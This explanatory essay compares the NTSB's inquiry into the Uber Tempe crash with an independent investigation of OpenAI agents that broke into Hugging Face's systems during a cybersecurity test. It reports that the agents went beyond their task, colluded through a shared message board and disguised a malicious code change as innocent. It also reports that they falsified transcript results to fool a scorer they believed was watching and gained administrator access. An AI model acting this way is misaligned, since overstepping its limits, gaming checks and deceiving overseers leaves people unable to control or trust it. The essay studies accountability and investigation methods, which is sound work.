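The wording of an explanation can affect where people place fault. "The car expected the cyclist to stay in her lane" makes the car sound like a driver who misjudged a situation. "Uber's software assumed that bicycles follow their lanes and discarded earlier positions after each reclassification" describes the same event but directs attention to design choices that people made. Investigators can insist on the second kind of explanation and name the company responsible for those choices. The NTSB largely did this, and its detailed account of the software supported its findings against Uber.

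### Investigating agents through their own records

AI agents built on language models leave much longer records than a car does, and those records often include the agent's written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then let an outside team examine the agents' behaviour. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and the limits of their access.

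The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The plan had been for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment from the company, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions.

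The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would be effective. Before this investigation, METR had called for inquiries into root causes as well, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

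The contrast with Tempe is considerable:

| | Tempe crash | OpenAI–Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 months from crash to report | Six days on the premises |
| Evidence from outside the company | Volvo's modules, police, phone records, visits to the site | Hugging Face's published timeline |
| Further tests of the system | Uber simulated the crash with newer software | The team could not run the main model |
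| Control over publication | The NTSB published its own report | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI could redact information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, and the team paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues also admit that, while drafting, they considered METR's working relationships with AI companies and the risk of discouraging future cooperation. They stand by their conclusions, but an outsider can't easily tell how those concerns affected the report.

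### How the team read the record

The main source was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another in a shared software store. The team also had about 1,300 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, and probably not in six months.

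The researchers therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents searched the records, looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect, producing well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked samples but often had to rely on the agents' judgement because both the messages and the analysis were hard to understand.

This caused some known errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and given the change an innocent-sounding description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that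 the first had overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict because it was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected them. Having a different company's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts could have been a useful check, though that model might have made some of the same mistakes.

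The team tested whether the record was reasonably complete by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this sample, it concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so it estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A reviewer without technical training could ask any company for the same kind of check.

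The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained results that an agent had falsified by making it look as if a different command had run. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but its search had missed some falsified results, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had argued that AI systems had the advantage of being able to store their steps exactly and feeling no social pressure. But these agents had something close to a motive for altering the record, because they believed that an automated scorer would read it and fail them for cheating.

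That belief was wrong, since OpenAI had not set up such a check. A list of commands would have shown the agents trying to alter their transcripts, but without the reasoning text, investigators probably wouldn't have known that the agents were trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. The reasoning is more credible because it fits what the agents did next. It may still be incomplete, because a model's written reasons may omit something that influenced its decisions.

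### What remained uncertain

The standard for judging the agents was unusually clear, but it was harder to determine why they violated it. They were instructed to use only one specified weakness in each target program, and their reasoning shows they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the agents' misbehavior. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, found one another's messages and began to work together. This explanation is plausible, and the order of events and what the agents wrote support it. A direct test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still misbehaved. The team couldn't do that because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said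 its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The team also could not rule out that agents had deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied them. It considered this unlikely because it had seen agents try but not succeed. However, by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. The team couldn't check the transcripts from that later period because they were outside the investigation.

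One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions because the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations. If so, part of the fault lay in how OpenAI had trained them to respond to one another. Investigating that possibility was outside the agreed scope.
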